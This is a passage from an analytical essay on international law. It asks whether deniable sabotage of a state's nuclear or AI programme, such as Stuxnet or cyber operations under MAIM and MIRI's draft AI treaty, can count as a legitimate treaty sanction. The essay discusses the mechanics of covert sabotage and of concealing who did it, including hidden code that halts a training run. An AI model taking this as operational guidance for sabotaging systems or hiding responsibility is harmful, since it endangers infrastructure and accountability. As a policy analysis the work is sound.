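| March 2007 | Stopped giving early notice of plans for new facilities | New Security Council sanctions |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol again and withheld camera recordings | American sanctions, and the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
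| June–December 2021 | Kept the agency's cameras out of Karaj | The attack on Karaj |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 cameras | A critical resolution by the Board |

The restrictions of 2006 and 2007 strongly support the critics. Iran imposed them before the main waves of Stuxnet and years before it knew about the worm, so they can't have been revenge for it. In 2022 Iran again responded to a decision by the Board. Sabotage also does not always lead to restrictions. In January 2016, just over five years after Stuxnet became public, Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol and accepted unusually close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.

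The February 2021 restrictions are harder to explain. Iran's parliament ordered them in a law it passed within days of Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020. But a bill was already under discussion, and the law's stated purpose was to get economic sanctions lifted. The killing probably made the law easier to pass, but parliament might have passed something similar anyway.

Karaj is the best evidence that sabotage itself can lead a state to restrict the agency's access. After somebody attacked the workshop there, Iran kept the agency's cameras out and gave the attack as its reason, while still letting inspectors service cameras elsewhere. But Iran also stood to gain from the restriction, because without cameras the agency could not tell how many centrifuge parts the workshop was making. The wider restrictions seem to have had more to do with sanctions and Board votes than with sabotage. Still,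 the sabotage gave Iran an argument for secrecy that the agency could never fully answer, and that Iran could use even if it did not believe it.

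## Can a regime own an act and still hide who did it?

When one government secretly sabotages a violator, the other members can't tell whether anyone had authority for it. A treaty body could settle that by taking responsibility for the damage while keeping the saboteur's name secret, much as a court answers for what a hooded executioner does. No treaty body is known to have done this, so the four arrangements below are the author's own analysis, although governments and courts have tried parts of each. All four assume that the regime's board has already found the accused state in breach and said so publicly, because without that finding they would only give a state better cover for acting on its own suspicions.

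Whether a capable state would agree to any of them depends on why it wants to stay hidden. It may fear retaliation. It may want to keep secret the agents and software flaws it used to get into the plant, so that it can use them again. Or it may not want to admit breaking the law, a concern Schlesinger raised with Kennedy over Cuba. A valid mandate removes most of the last reason but doesn't affect the other two.

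### An open mandate without a name

Under an open mandate, the council votes publicly to authorise measures against the accused state. It announces that measures will follow, or that a member has taken them, but never names the member.

A regime can authorise an act without naming who will carry it out, as the Security Council usually does. In resolution 1973, of March 2011, it authorised force in Libya by any members that had notified the UN Secretary-General, and asked them to report what they did. The lack of names made no difference there because everyone could see whose aircraft were over Libya, but it would make a difference with deniable sabotage.

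The United States did something similar in October 2025. President Trump confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela, hours after the *New York Times* reported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). He cited drugs and migration as reasons but did not say what the agency would do. Venezuela's foreign ministry called the statement itself a very serious violation of international law and urged other countries to denounce it, as Ammon News' *Trump Confirms CIA is Conducting Covert Operations Inside Venezuela* reports. A saboteur would see that reply as a drawback of owning the act, but a regime would benefit from it because the accused state would know where to take its complaint. The comparison fails on authority, because the president spoke for one government and not for a treaty body.

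An open mandate can pass all five tests. Lawful form is the hardest to pass, because it depends on which council votes. The Security Council could authorise destructive sabotage under Article 42 of the UN Charter, but a treaty's own council has only the powers its members gave it.

The regime would also have to answer for mistakes without exposing the state that made them. In 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm that its peacekeepers had done to Belgians in the Congo. The UN paid as an organisation, although the troops came from many countries. A treaty regime could set up a fund that pays in the same way, so that the owner of a wrecked hospital server could claim compensation without proving who wrecked it.

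The acting state can keep its methods secret under this arrangement, but its identity is harder to hide. Suppose the accused state thinks four governments could have broken into its plant, only two of which belong to the regime. The regime's announcement rules out an accident and narrows the suspects from four to two. The acting state would then have less deniability than the makers of Stuxnet had at first, so an open mandate suits a government that worries more about the law than about retaliation.

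Hiding who carried out the sabotage also puts other members at risk. If the accused state can't reach the likely saboteur, it may retaliate against a weaker member, perhaps one that voted against the measure or had no seat on the council. That member would suffer for an act it could not debate. The council could reduce this unfairness by debating general limits on the sanction and keeping only the operational details secret. For example, the limits could confine the sanction to enrichment equipment, rule out any risk to life and require it to end when enrichment stops.

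Once a mandate is public, others may claim to have acted under it. A rival could use it to excuse a private attack, and a member could take credit for an accident. The council can expose such claims only if the real saboteur has registered with it beforehand, as states did over Libya. Even then, the council has to be consistent, because if it disowned three breakdowns and said nothing about a fourth, observers would take its silence as a confession.

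### A sealed mandate

The council could instead decide in private, tell only the state that will act, and publish the mandate after a fixed time, say a year.

Courts do something like this with sealed warrants. Under US federal law, a judge can approve a wiretap without telling the person whose calls the police will hear. The person named in the order must receive notice within 90 days of the wiretap's end, unless a judge agrees to a delay. In April 2021, in a case closer to sabotage, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned computers and delete malicious code that hackers had left there. The owners did not know in advance. The Justice Department announced the operation within days, and the FBI began notifying them.

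But courts use sealed warrants to collect evidence or stop a harm, not to punish anyone. American law also restricts secret seizures more than secret searches. When a judge lets officers search a building and tell the owner later, they generally may not remove property unless the judge finds a need to do so. A judge is also supposed to be impartial, while the governments on a treaty council may be rivals of the accused state.

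The American rules on covert action fit the politics better. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first state in writing that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The law calls this document a finding, but it authorizes the action and does not determine whether there was a breach. It must name each agency that will take a significant part and specify whether outsiders will help. In an emergency, the president may decide first but must put the decision in writing within 48 hours.

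The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight congressional leaders from both parties. After 180 days the president must either open the finding to all the committees' members or give the leaders written reasons for keeping it restricted. The president must also record who learned of the finding and when, and have a written plan in case the secret gets out. A treaty council could copy nearly all of this procedure.

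It would be copying a weak check, though. The president must inform the committees but doesn't need their consent. The statute forbids findings that would violate the Constitution or American statutes, but doesn't mention international law. As the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains, the rules also exempt "traditional military activities", which can look much like covert action. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) warns that even unacknowledged killings in a country that has not consented may fall outside the rules. An Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2025) suggested that President Trump may have expected less scrutiny from lawmakers by giving the CIA, rather than the military, what appeared to be the first strike on Venezuelan soil.

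More importantly for a treaty regime, the president never has to tell the target. A finding establishes only within one government who authorised the act, and the rest of the world may not hear of it for decades.

Congress can also keep secrets more easily than an international council can. Suppose that each person who learns of a planned operation has a 1% chance of giving it away (an invented figure). If eight people know, the chance of a leak is about 8%. If fifteen delegations each tell ten officials, 150 people know, and the chance is about 78%. A single disloyal member can also raise the risk sharply. If one of the eight is a friend of the accused state and has a 50% chance of warning it, the chance of a leak rises from about 8% to about 53%.

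The accused state may even sit on the council. Rwanda held a Security Council seat in 1994, while its government was carrying out a genocide. It could follow the Council's private discussions of the killing, and in May it voted against the arms embargo the Council imposed on it. A UN inquiry later criticised this access. The Council could not have kept a sealed mandate against Rwanda secret from its government.

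A small committee that excludes the accused state and its allies is the obvious remedy, but the excluded members would then bear responsibility for a decision they were not allowed to hear, and the accused state's friends would say that its enemies had chosen the judges. It would help if the full council publicly set the general rules, including what a saboteur may damage and what kind of finding must come first, and the committee only applied them. If a spokesperson denied the operation, the regime would still be lying to its own excluded members, so it would need a firm policy of never commenting on any breakdown.

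Members might also suspect that the committee had written the mandate after the event to protect a friend. A fairly good answer is for the regime to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the mandate on the day the committee signs it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. If the text includes some random characters, nobody can work back from the string to the words. When the regime later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that it matches, which would prove that the mandate came before the damage. Publishing a fingerprint only when there was a mandate would reveal that one existed, so the regime would have to publish one every month, usually from a blank document. To connect the mandate to the damage, the text should also describe which machines are to fail and roughly when.

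While the mandate is sealed, the acting state can deny the sabotage as easily as if it had acted alone. If the published text leaves out its name, it may be able to deny it permanently. But the accused state can't recognise the sabotage as a penalty until someone says it is one. A sealed mandate therefore passes the tests of recognisable meaning and answerability only when the regime publishes it, and never passes them if the regime keeps extending the secrecy, as the American rules allow.

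### Private notice and review afterwards

A state that can't get a mandate in time might act first and then explain privately to the council, the accused state or both. The council would then review the act. Because the state decides alone, its act can become the regime's only if the council later adopts it.

Under American law, a presidential finding may not approve a covert action that has already happened. Congress added that ban in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair. In December 1985 President Reagan had signed a finding that tried to retroactively approve the CIA's part in a secret shipment of missiles to Iran.

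The legal scholar Oren Gross is more open to later approval. He argues that in an emergency, officials may break the law if they then disclose what they did and let the public decide whether to forgive them. Chesterman (2007), in *Secrets and Lies*, objects that officials usually want to hide such acts. Disclosure would mean admitting guilt with no assurance of approval, so the reasoning that led them to break the law will also lead them to keep quiet. A saboteur would face the same choice, since notifying the council would mean confessing to governments that might condemn it or leak the confession.

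In practice, reviews have usually followed exposure. In 1960, agents from Israel's Mossad abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. Argentina complained to the Security Council, which declared that such acts infringe a member's sovereignty and called on Israel to make reparation. *Pragmatism and Principle* (Forcese 2016) recounts that the two governments then settled the matter with a joint statement acknowledging the role of "Israeli nationals" in the breach of Argentina's sovereignty. The statement settled which country had to make amends without naming Mossad. But Israel had already announced that it was holding Eichmann, and the Council reviewed the abduction as a wrong done to Argentina, without ever considering whether to adopt the act as its own.

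Reviewers would also need standards. Reisman and Baker (1992), in *Regulating Covert Action*, made one of the most detailed attempts to provide some. Michael Reisman is a law professor, and James Baker later became legal adviser to the US National Security Council. They proposed judging a covert operation by four questions, which Deeks (2016), in *Confronting and Adapting*, quotes:

- Does it promote the basic policy objectives of the UN Charter, such as self-determination?
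- Does it add to or detract from "minimum world order"?
- Is it consistent with the circumstances in which the law would allow open force?
- Did the state first try less coercive measures that might plausibly have worked?

They also list matters to consider in each case, including the authority for the act and its "effects as a sanction". They count these effects as one factor in whether an operation is lawful, even if no treaty body ordered the operation.

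The questions have mixed answers when applied to Stuxnet. The Security Council had tried milder measures since 2006, which counts in the saboteurs' favour. If the worm was a use of force, it fails the question about open force, because nobody had authorised force and Iran had not attacked. On world order, one reviewer might say that the worm made an air raid less likely, and another that it encouraged governments to break into one another's plants. Deeks objects that this approach gives the acting state almost unlimited discretion and depends heavily on whether its cause is right. The objection is somewhat weaker if a treaty council asks the questions instead of the saboteur, although the council's members would still disagree about world order.

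Forcese makes a more fundamental objection, in reply to two proposed compromises, that secrecy doesn't change an act's legal status. Reisman and Baker want judgements of lawfulness to take account of both international law's official rules, which they call its "myth system", and the "operational code" that governments follow in practice. Deeks proposes a sliding scale on which states would strictly apply rules that protect individuals and more loosely apply rules that protect other states. Forcese replies that governments do sometimes break the law for reasons they think good, but lawyers should still be able to call it a breach. Forcese compares international law to grammar, which doesn't dictate what people say but lets others judge how they say it. If the rules change to fit each operation, lawyers have no fixed standard to judge it by.

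A review panel could respect this by treating a good justification as a reason for a lighter penalty, an alternative that Chesterman discusses. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1804, a naval captain had to pay for an unlawful act at sea. Congress later reimbursed the captain with interest, but the act remained unlawful. A treaty council could likewise be lenient with a saboteur who had good reasons, but the sabotage would then be a forgiven wrong and not a sanction.

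Private notice to the accused state alone doesn't help much. Only that state would learn why its machines had failed, and the saboteur could deny having sent the message. If the accused state published it, the saboteur would lose its deniability without gaining the regime's approval. The saboteur stays hidden only if everyone who receives the notice keeps quiet, and then nobody has publicly answered for the act.

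### Standing permission in the treaty

The members could settle the question when they write the treaty by agreeing that once the board finds a serious breach, any member may take certain measures against the violator, as long as it reports them. One draft AI agreement contains a similar reporting clause.

Standing permission has a legal advantage because the accused state agreed to it on joining the treaty. The members would also be changing the rule openly, which avoids Forcese's objection to excusing breaches of it. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent years in advance to force on its own territory, so the permission would be safer if it covered only reversible measures, such as slowing a computing cluster. A violator might also leave the treaty to end its consent.

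Cyprus shows what can happen when each state decides for itself whether the conditions are met. In a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed the new country's constitutional order. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore that order. In July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, Turkey invoked this right and invaded. Cyprus denied that "action" included force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. A treaty regime should therefore require a board decision before the permission applies, list the permitted measures and let the council end them.

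The duty to report has a precedent in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The United States did not report the CIA's secret mining of Nicaragua's harbours in 1984. Two years later the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States and remarked that its failure to report hardly fitted its claim to be acting in collective self-defence. A reporting rule can count against a state that ignores it, but only once others know who acted. In this case Nicaragua sued, and the American role was already public.

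A member could also wait to see how the operation went, then report a success and keep quiet about a failure. To prevent that, the treaty could require each member to file a sealed report with a small secretariat before acting and to report the results soon afterwards. Baker (2007), in *What's International Law Got to Do With It?*, argues that procedures fixed in law hold up better under secrecy and time pressure. That is a good reason to settle these details in the treaty instead of during a crisis.

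The secretariat would then announce that a member had taken measures under the treaty, name the breach and say how the accused state could end the measures. It would not name the member. The accused state could guess who it was, as it could under an open mandate, but the member's methods would stay secret and only a few officials would know its name.

The table applies when the board has publicly found a breach and the acting state stays within its instructions. The last row covers what the acting state can still hide.

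| Test | Open mandate | Sealed mandate | Private notice, then review | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Met | Met | Met | Met, if the board's finding triggers the permission |
| Mandate | Met | Met, though outsiders can't check until publication | Not met at the time; the council may adopt the act later | Met in general terms, since nobody votes on the particular act |
| Lawful form | Met, if the council has the power to authorise the damage | Same as for an open mandate | Only if the act is lawful without a mandate | Probably met for reversible measures; disputed for force |
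| Recognisable meaning | Met | Met only on publication | Met for whoever receives the notice; for everyone only if the council publishes its review | Met, if the secretariat announces the measure |
| Someone who answers for it | Met by the council | Met only on publication | Not met unless the council publicly adopts the act or the state admits it | Met, if the regime agrees to answer for reported acts |
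| Still deniable? | Methods yes; name only weakly | Yes, until a leak or publication; the name perhaps for longer | Only while every recipient keeps quiet | Methods yes; name only weakly |

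## What proposed AI agreements say about sabotage

No binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But the summit produced no binding agreement on AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

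The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In late November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

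For now, we can apply the five tests only to proposals. The best-known proposal does not rely on a treaty, while another is a full draft treaty that explicitly permits sabotage.

### Threats between rivals

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that a government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would fear that the rival might dominate it permanently or lose control of the system. They expected such a government to sabotage the project before the rival could finish it. Since every government can foresee this, each has a reason to hold back its own project.

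The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, however, states would threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. The sabotage would escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Critics doubt that the threats would work. In *Refining MAIM*, one of the more detailed critiques, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argues that a government couldn't reliably tell when a rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested drawing that line where thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help, but companies approach that point gradually and mostly out of sight. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections,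 yet a government would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them, because developers can go back to the last undamaged copy of a model. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other's projects without stopping them.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical mistake. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a project that had not crossed any line, with no inspection agency or board to correct the mistake first.

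Governments may also be unwilling to carry out sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that training an AI model is currently considered normal, unlike firing missiles at a data centre. A saboteur would risk severe retaliation, since the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

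In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that most of the dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think clearer warnings, a known ladder of escalation and some verification would make the race less dangerous. RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be defending themselves.

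### Why a threat is not yet a sanction

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right on every point, sabotage under MAIM would not be a treaty regime's sanction. A red line set by a rival state does not create a treaty obligation, so crossing it does not breach a treaty. MAIM also has no common body to determine that a breach has occurred or authorize a response.

Without a treaty, the sabotage is also harder to justify legally. A countermeasure has to respond to a breach of international law, and no general rule forbids a country from training a large model. The saboteur would probably have to claim self-defence, and even a successful claim would not make the act a regime's sanction.

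Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", meaning that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it could not identify the saboteur. This seems correct about deterrence, since a company may decide not to build on a flood plain without knowing who would be at fault for a flood. But the same feature makes MAIM a poor model for a sanction, because somebody must take responsibility for a sanction.

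It also conflicts somewhat with their argument that early sabotage could itself signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Large training runs often break down for ordinary reasons. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, when it trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. A government whose training run kept failing could easily mistake covert sabotage for ordinary breakdowns, so someone would have to explain the sabotage for the warning to get through.

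Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They don't claim that bare threats amount to a treaty regime. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include a related question in a list of about 400 research topics: "Should the red lines and deterrence regime be codified via international agreements?" They also ask what that would look like.

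If both rivals accepted a red line in a treaty, crossing it would be a breach. They could also agree on how to watch for violations and which responses to allow. Barnett and Scher worry that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and had time to react, and a treaty could help with both.

But a treaty that came out of threats might not be valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state was coerced into it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A government that signed because its rival had threatened to bomb its data centres could later invoke Article 52 to disown the treaty. Lawyers would probably disagree about whether a threat of purely digital sabotage would also make a treaty void. And if the treaty let each side decide for itself when the other had violated it, both would gain a right to carry out their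 threats without any shared way of judging violations.

### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty that makes such threats explicit. They explain that other agreements often leave this kind of deterrence implicit. They wrote it into theirs because they consider it central to the treaty's success, and because this let them add rules against misuse. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

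The draft forbids anyone to train a model using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Members must declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance and let inspectors approve and monitor them. They must also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s at a declared site. A Coalition Technical Body carries out inspections under an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China.

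Articles X and XI set out how members deal with a suspected violation. A concerned member notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the concerned member can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). The accused state must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call. If the Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

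Sabotage that followed this route could pass the tests of breach and mandate, since the Council would have found a violation and recommended action. But Article III requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions, and the draft does not stop a member from voting on its own case. A challenge inspection also explicitly requires consensus. If the suspect is China or the United States, it can therefore block the inspection and, on the natural reading, the finding and the recommendation too.

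This gives the accused more protection than the treaties the draft takes as models. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA Board, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board decides by vote, so a single objector can't block a finding. They base challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The draft instead lets one objection keep the inspectors out.

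The veto is understandable, because neither superpower is likely to join a treaty that lets other countries order inspectors into its most secret laboratories. The designers try to make up for it by letting the United States and China check each other with their own intelligence services. The Technical Body must also give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. That would help each of them detect cheating, but it would also give the two most capable potential saboteurs a detailed map of everyone's chips. Iran complained of something similar in the IAEA's published centrifuge counts.

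### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII governs Protective Actions. Its first paragraph bases them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could arrive quickly. This is the draft's weakest legal argument, because Article 51 applies when an armed attack occurs, and treaty members can't agree to widen that exception to the Charter's ban on force when their Charter obligations come first. The consent the accused state gave when it joined is a better basis, at least for reversible measures.

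The second paragraph lets any member act on "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The paragraph doesn't require the Council to find a breach, and it doesn't specify who judges the evidence, so in practice the acting state would judge it.

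Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. A rival state therefore needs evidence of a large, unauthorised training run, but doesn't need to prove what the developers intended. This makes a violation much easier to establish than a breach of the NPT's ban on "manufacturing" nuclear weapons, but the rival state still establishes it alone.

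The third paragraph lists the actions members may take, starting with "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", followed by seizing chips, military action to disable or destroy hardware, and physically disabling particular facilities. The next two paragraphs require members to minimise harm to civilians where practical and forbid them from using an action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

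The sixth paragraph, which matters most for deniable sabotage, requires a public statement to accompany each Protective Action "at initiation or as soon as security permits". The statement must give the action's purpose, the activities and equipment targeted, and the conditions for stopping, and must include a promise to stop once the target meets them. The seventh paragraph requires the action to end without delay when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the surrender or destruction of the chips is verified, or when the acting state tells the Technical Body that the threat has abated.

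In return, the eighth paragraph protects the acting state. Members agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. An action that meets "the above requirements" also doesn't count as aggression or justify the use of force. Those requirements include the public statement, so a state that sabotages a cluster and permanently denies it loses this protection, even if the target was guilty and the code harmed nothing else.

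The statement need not describe the saboteur's methods, so keeping them secret doesn't require withholding the statement forever on security grounds. The words "as soon as" imply that the time will come, and the paragraph would be pointless if it never did. Under the ninth paragraph, the Council also reviews each Protective Action, which it can't do if nobody reports the action.

The draft does not require the statement to name the acting state, and it doesn't specify who must publish the statement. The Technical Body could perhaps publish it for an unnamed member, much like the secretariat in the standing-permission design. These omissions are probably an oversight, since the promise to stop has to come from whoever can stop. But as written, the draft rules out permanent denial of the act more clearly than it rules out hiding who did it.

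Scher and colleagues list Stuxnet among the precedents for Protective Actions. It is a reasonable precedent for the technique, but it would not meet the requirements of Article XII, because nobody explained its purpose, told Iran how to make it stop, or submitted it for review.

Article XII also applies to states that never joined, and Article XV keeps it in force against states that leave. A state that never joined can't breach the treaty and hasn't consented to sabotage, so an attack on it couldn't be the regime's sanction, even with a public statement. For states that leave, the draft cites the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, three years after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. An AI treaty could use that authority only through the Security Council.

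### A training run that takes three days

A large cluster can reach the training limit before the deadlines in Articles X and XI pass. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run gets 40% of that, a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second and reach the limit of 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the run takes about 69 hours. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a declared site, would need about five years.

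Suppose a member secretly starts a run on 10,000 chips and another member detects it after 12 hours, an optimistic guess. The five days for an explanation presumably start when the accuser raises its concern.

| Hours after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The run passes 10^22 FLOP, so the state should have declared it in advance |
| 12 | Another member detects the run and raises a concern |
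| 48 | Deadline for the accused state to acknowledge the concern |
| 69 | The run passes the limit of 10^24 FLOP |
| 132 | Deadline for the accused state to explain itself |
| 156 | Deadline for letting inspectors in, if the Council calls for them as soon as the explanation is overdue |

The inspectors could arrive more than three days too late. With 1,000 chips, the same procedure would finish about 22 days before the run reached the limit. The draft may also allow a faster route, because Article X lets a member request an inspection and doesn't explicitly require it to wait for an explanation first. If the Council agreed at hour 12, inspectors would be inside by hour 36, when the faster run was about halfway to the limit. Scher and colleagues hope members will usually be able to wait for a ruling. On this route they could, if the accused state either isn't on the Council or doesn't object.

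Missing the limit by three days isn't necessarily an emergency, though. By hour 156 the run would have used about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, at about 3 × 10^24, and that model did not cause a catastrophe. The draft's limit is deliberately low, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computation and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. So a member that acted at hour 70 without waiting would need a reason beyond the amount of computation, such as evidence of a new training method or of a much larger cluster. A run on 100,000 chips would pass the limit in about seven hours, and a member facing that could more fairly claim that it had no time to ask.

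Now suppose the second member doesn't wait. At hour 40 it plants removable code that stops the training program whenever it starts but damages nothing. The run hasn't yet reached 10^24 FLOP, but it is already a violation because the state never declared it.

If the state acts openly, it publishes a statement the same day that identifies the cluster, cites the undeclared run, and promises to remove the code once inspectors confirm that the run is over. The accused state then knows why its program keeps stopping and how to end the interruptions, and everyone knows whom to question. The treaty gave general permission for such measures, and a reversible one is probably lawful between members. The act has yet to pass only the breach test, because the accusation still rests on one state's evidence. If the Council later determines that there was a violation, the act passes that test too, and the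 regime can fairly treat it as its own.

If the accused is the United States or China, it can block that decision. If the acting state is the other superpower, it can block a ruling that its sabotage was unnecessary or excessive, since that also requires consensus in the Council. The two could then accuse each other indefinitely without a ruling against either. The sabotage would be openly explained and carried out under a treaty permission, which is much better than anonymous sabotage, but the regime would never have decided whether it was deserved.

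In this case, the acting state waits 30 days before publishing a full statement, so that the accused state can't find the code and restart the run. The words "as soon as security permits" may justify the delay, and the act can pass the last two tests from the day the statement is published. But until then, the accused state can't know that ending the run would end the disruption. It might give up the run after three days while the code keeps blocking lawful work.

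The sabotaged state might also have retaliated on day 10 against the state it suspected. The draft doesn't specify whether a later statement by the saboteur turns that retaliation into a violation. It would be fairer if it did not, since the sabotage did not yet meet the requirements for protection on day 10. A state that delays its statement should therefore expect no protection until it makes one. Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a message, but a saboteur has no fixed deadline for explaining an attack. A limit of, say, two weeks, with extensions only from the Technical Body, would remove most of this uncertainty.

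In this case, the acting state never admits the sabotage, and the accused state spends months looking for a fault in its software. The run was just as illegal and the code just as careful as before, but the act fails two of the tests because its meaning isn't recognisable and no one answers for it. It also fails to meet Article XII, so the accused state may treat it as an ordinary hostile act.

The accused state can also use the treaty against the state it suspects of sabotage. Article XI covers the misuse of Protective Actions, so the accused state can raise a concern under it, and the suspect then has the same 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the suspect carried out the sabotage, it must either admit this or mislead the other members in a formal procedure. The makers of Stuxnet never faced that choice under the NPT. But an accused state that has been hiding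 an illegal cluster may not want to draw attention to it, so some unadmitted sabotage would still go unchallenged.

A government might stay silent anyway, because the protection in Article XII is worth most to a saboteur who expects to be caught. In an example with invented numbers, the accused state would retaliate against an admitted act 20% of the time despite its promise, and against an unadmitted one whenever it identified the culprit. A saboteur with a 30% chance of being identified would be safer making the statement, but one with a 10% chance would be safer staying silent. The draft can make deniable sabotage illegal, but it gives the saboteurs least likely to be identified little reason to come forward.

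### Proposals from 2026

Some more recent proposals return to sabotage without a treaty. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the report *Superpowers and AGI* in 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes urged the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China develops AGI first. The report suggests that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

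Stokes may be right about retaliation, but the trigger for an attack in this plan is China's lead rather than a broken promise. Under MAIM both sides at least face the same threat, whereas here one side would attack because it was losing. Even if it attacked openly, it would not be enforcing a common rule.

Carrying out an attack openly is not enough to make it a treaty sanction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, after the United States struck Iran. Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain was hit because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Although the attacker and its stated reason were known, this was still an act of war by Iran on its own behalf, and no treaty body had found that Amazon or Bahrain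 had breached anything.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical deal under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. A jointly run secretariat would check records of chip use and ask for access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. Daley doesn't specify those consequences, so sabotage could in principle be among them. But Daley also applies Coe and Vaynman's warning about inspections to AI monitoring, and a government that expected sabotage would have even more reason to limit what the secretariat could see.

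Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two approaches to enforcement in the existing literature. In the first, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. Finke assumes that these penalties would be fairly weak and that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputational pressure, like outcasting, works only if other states know about the violation, so deniable sabotage does not strengthen it.

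In the second approach, the members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. The chips work only while the other members keep approving them, so any member can stop a violator by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention similar options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave them out of their draft.

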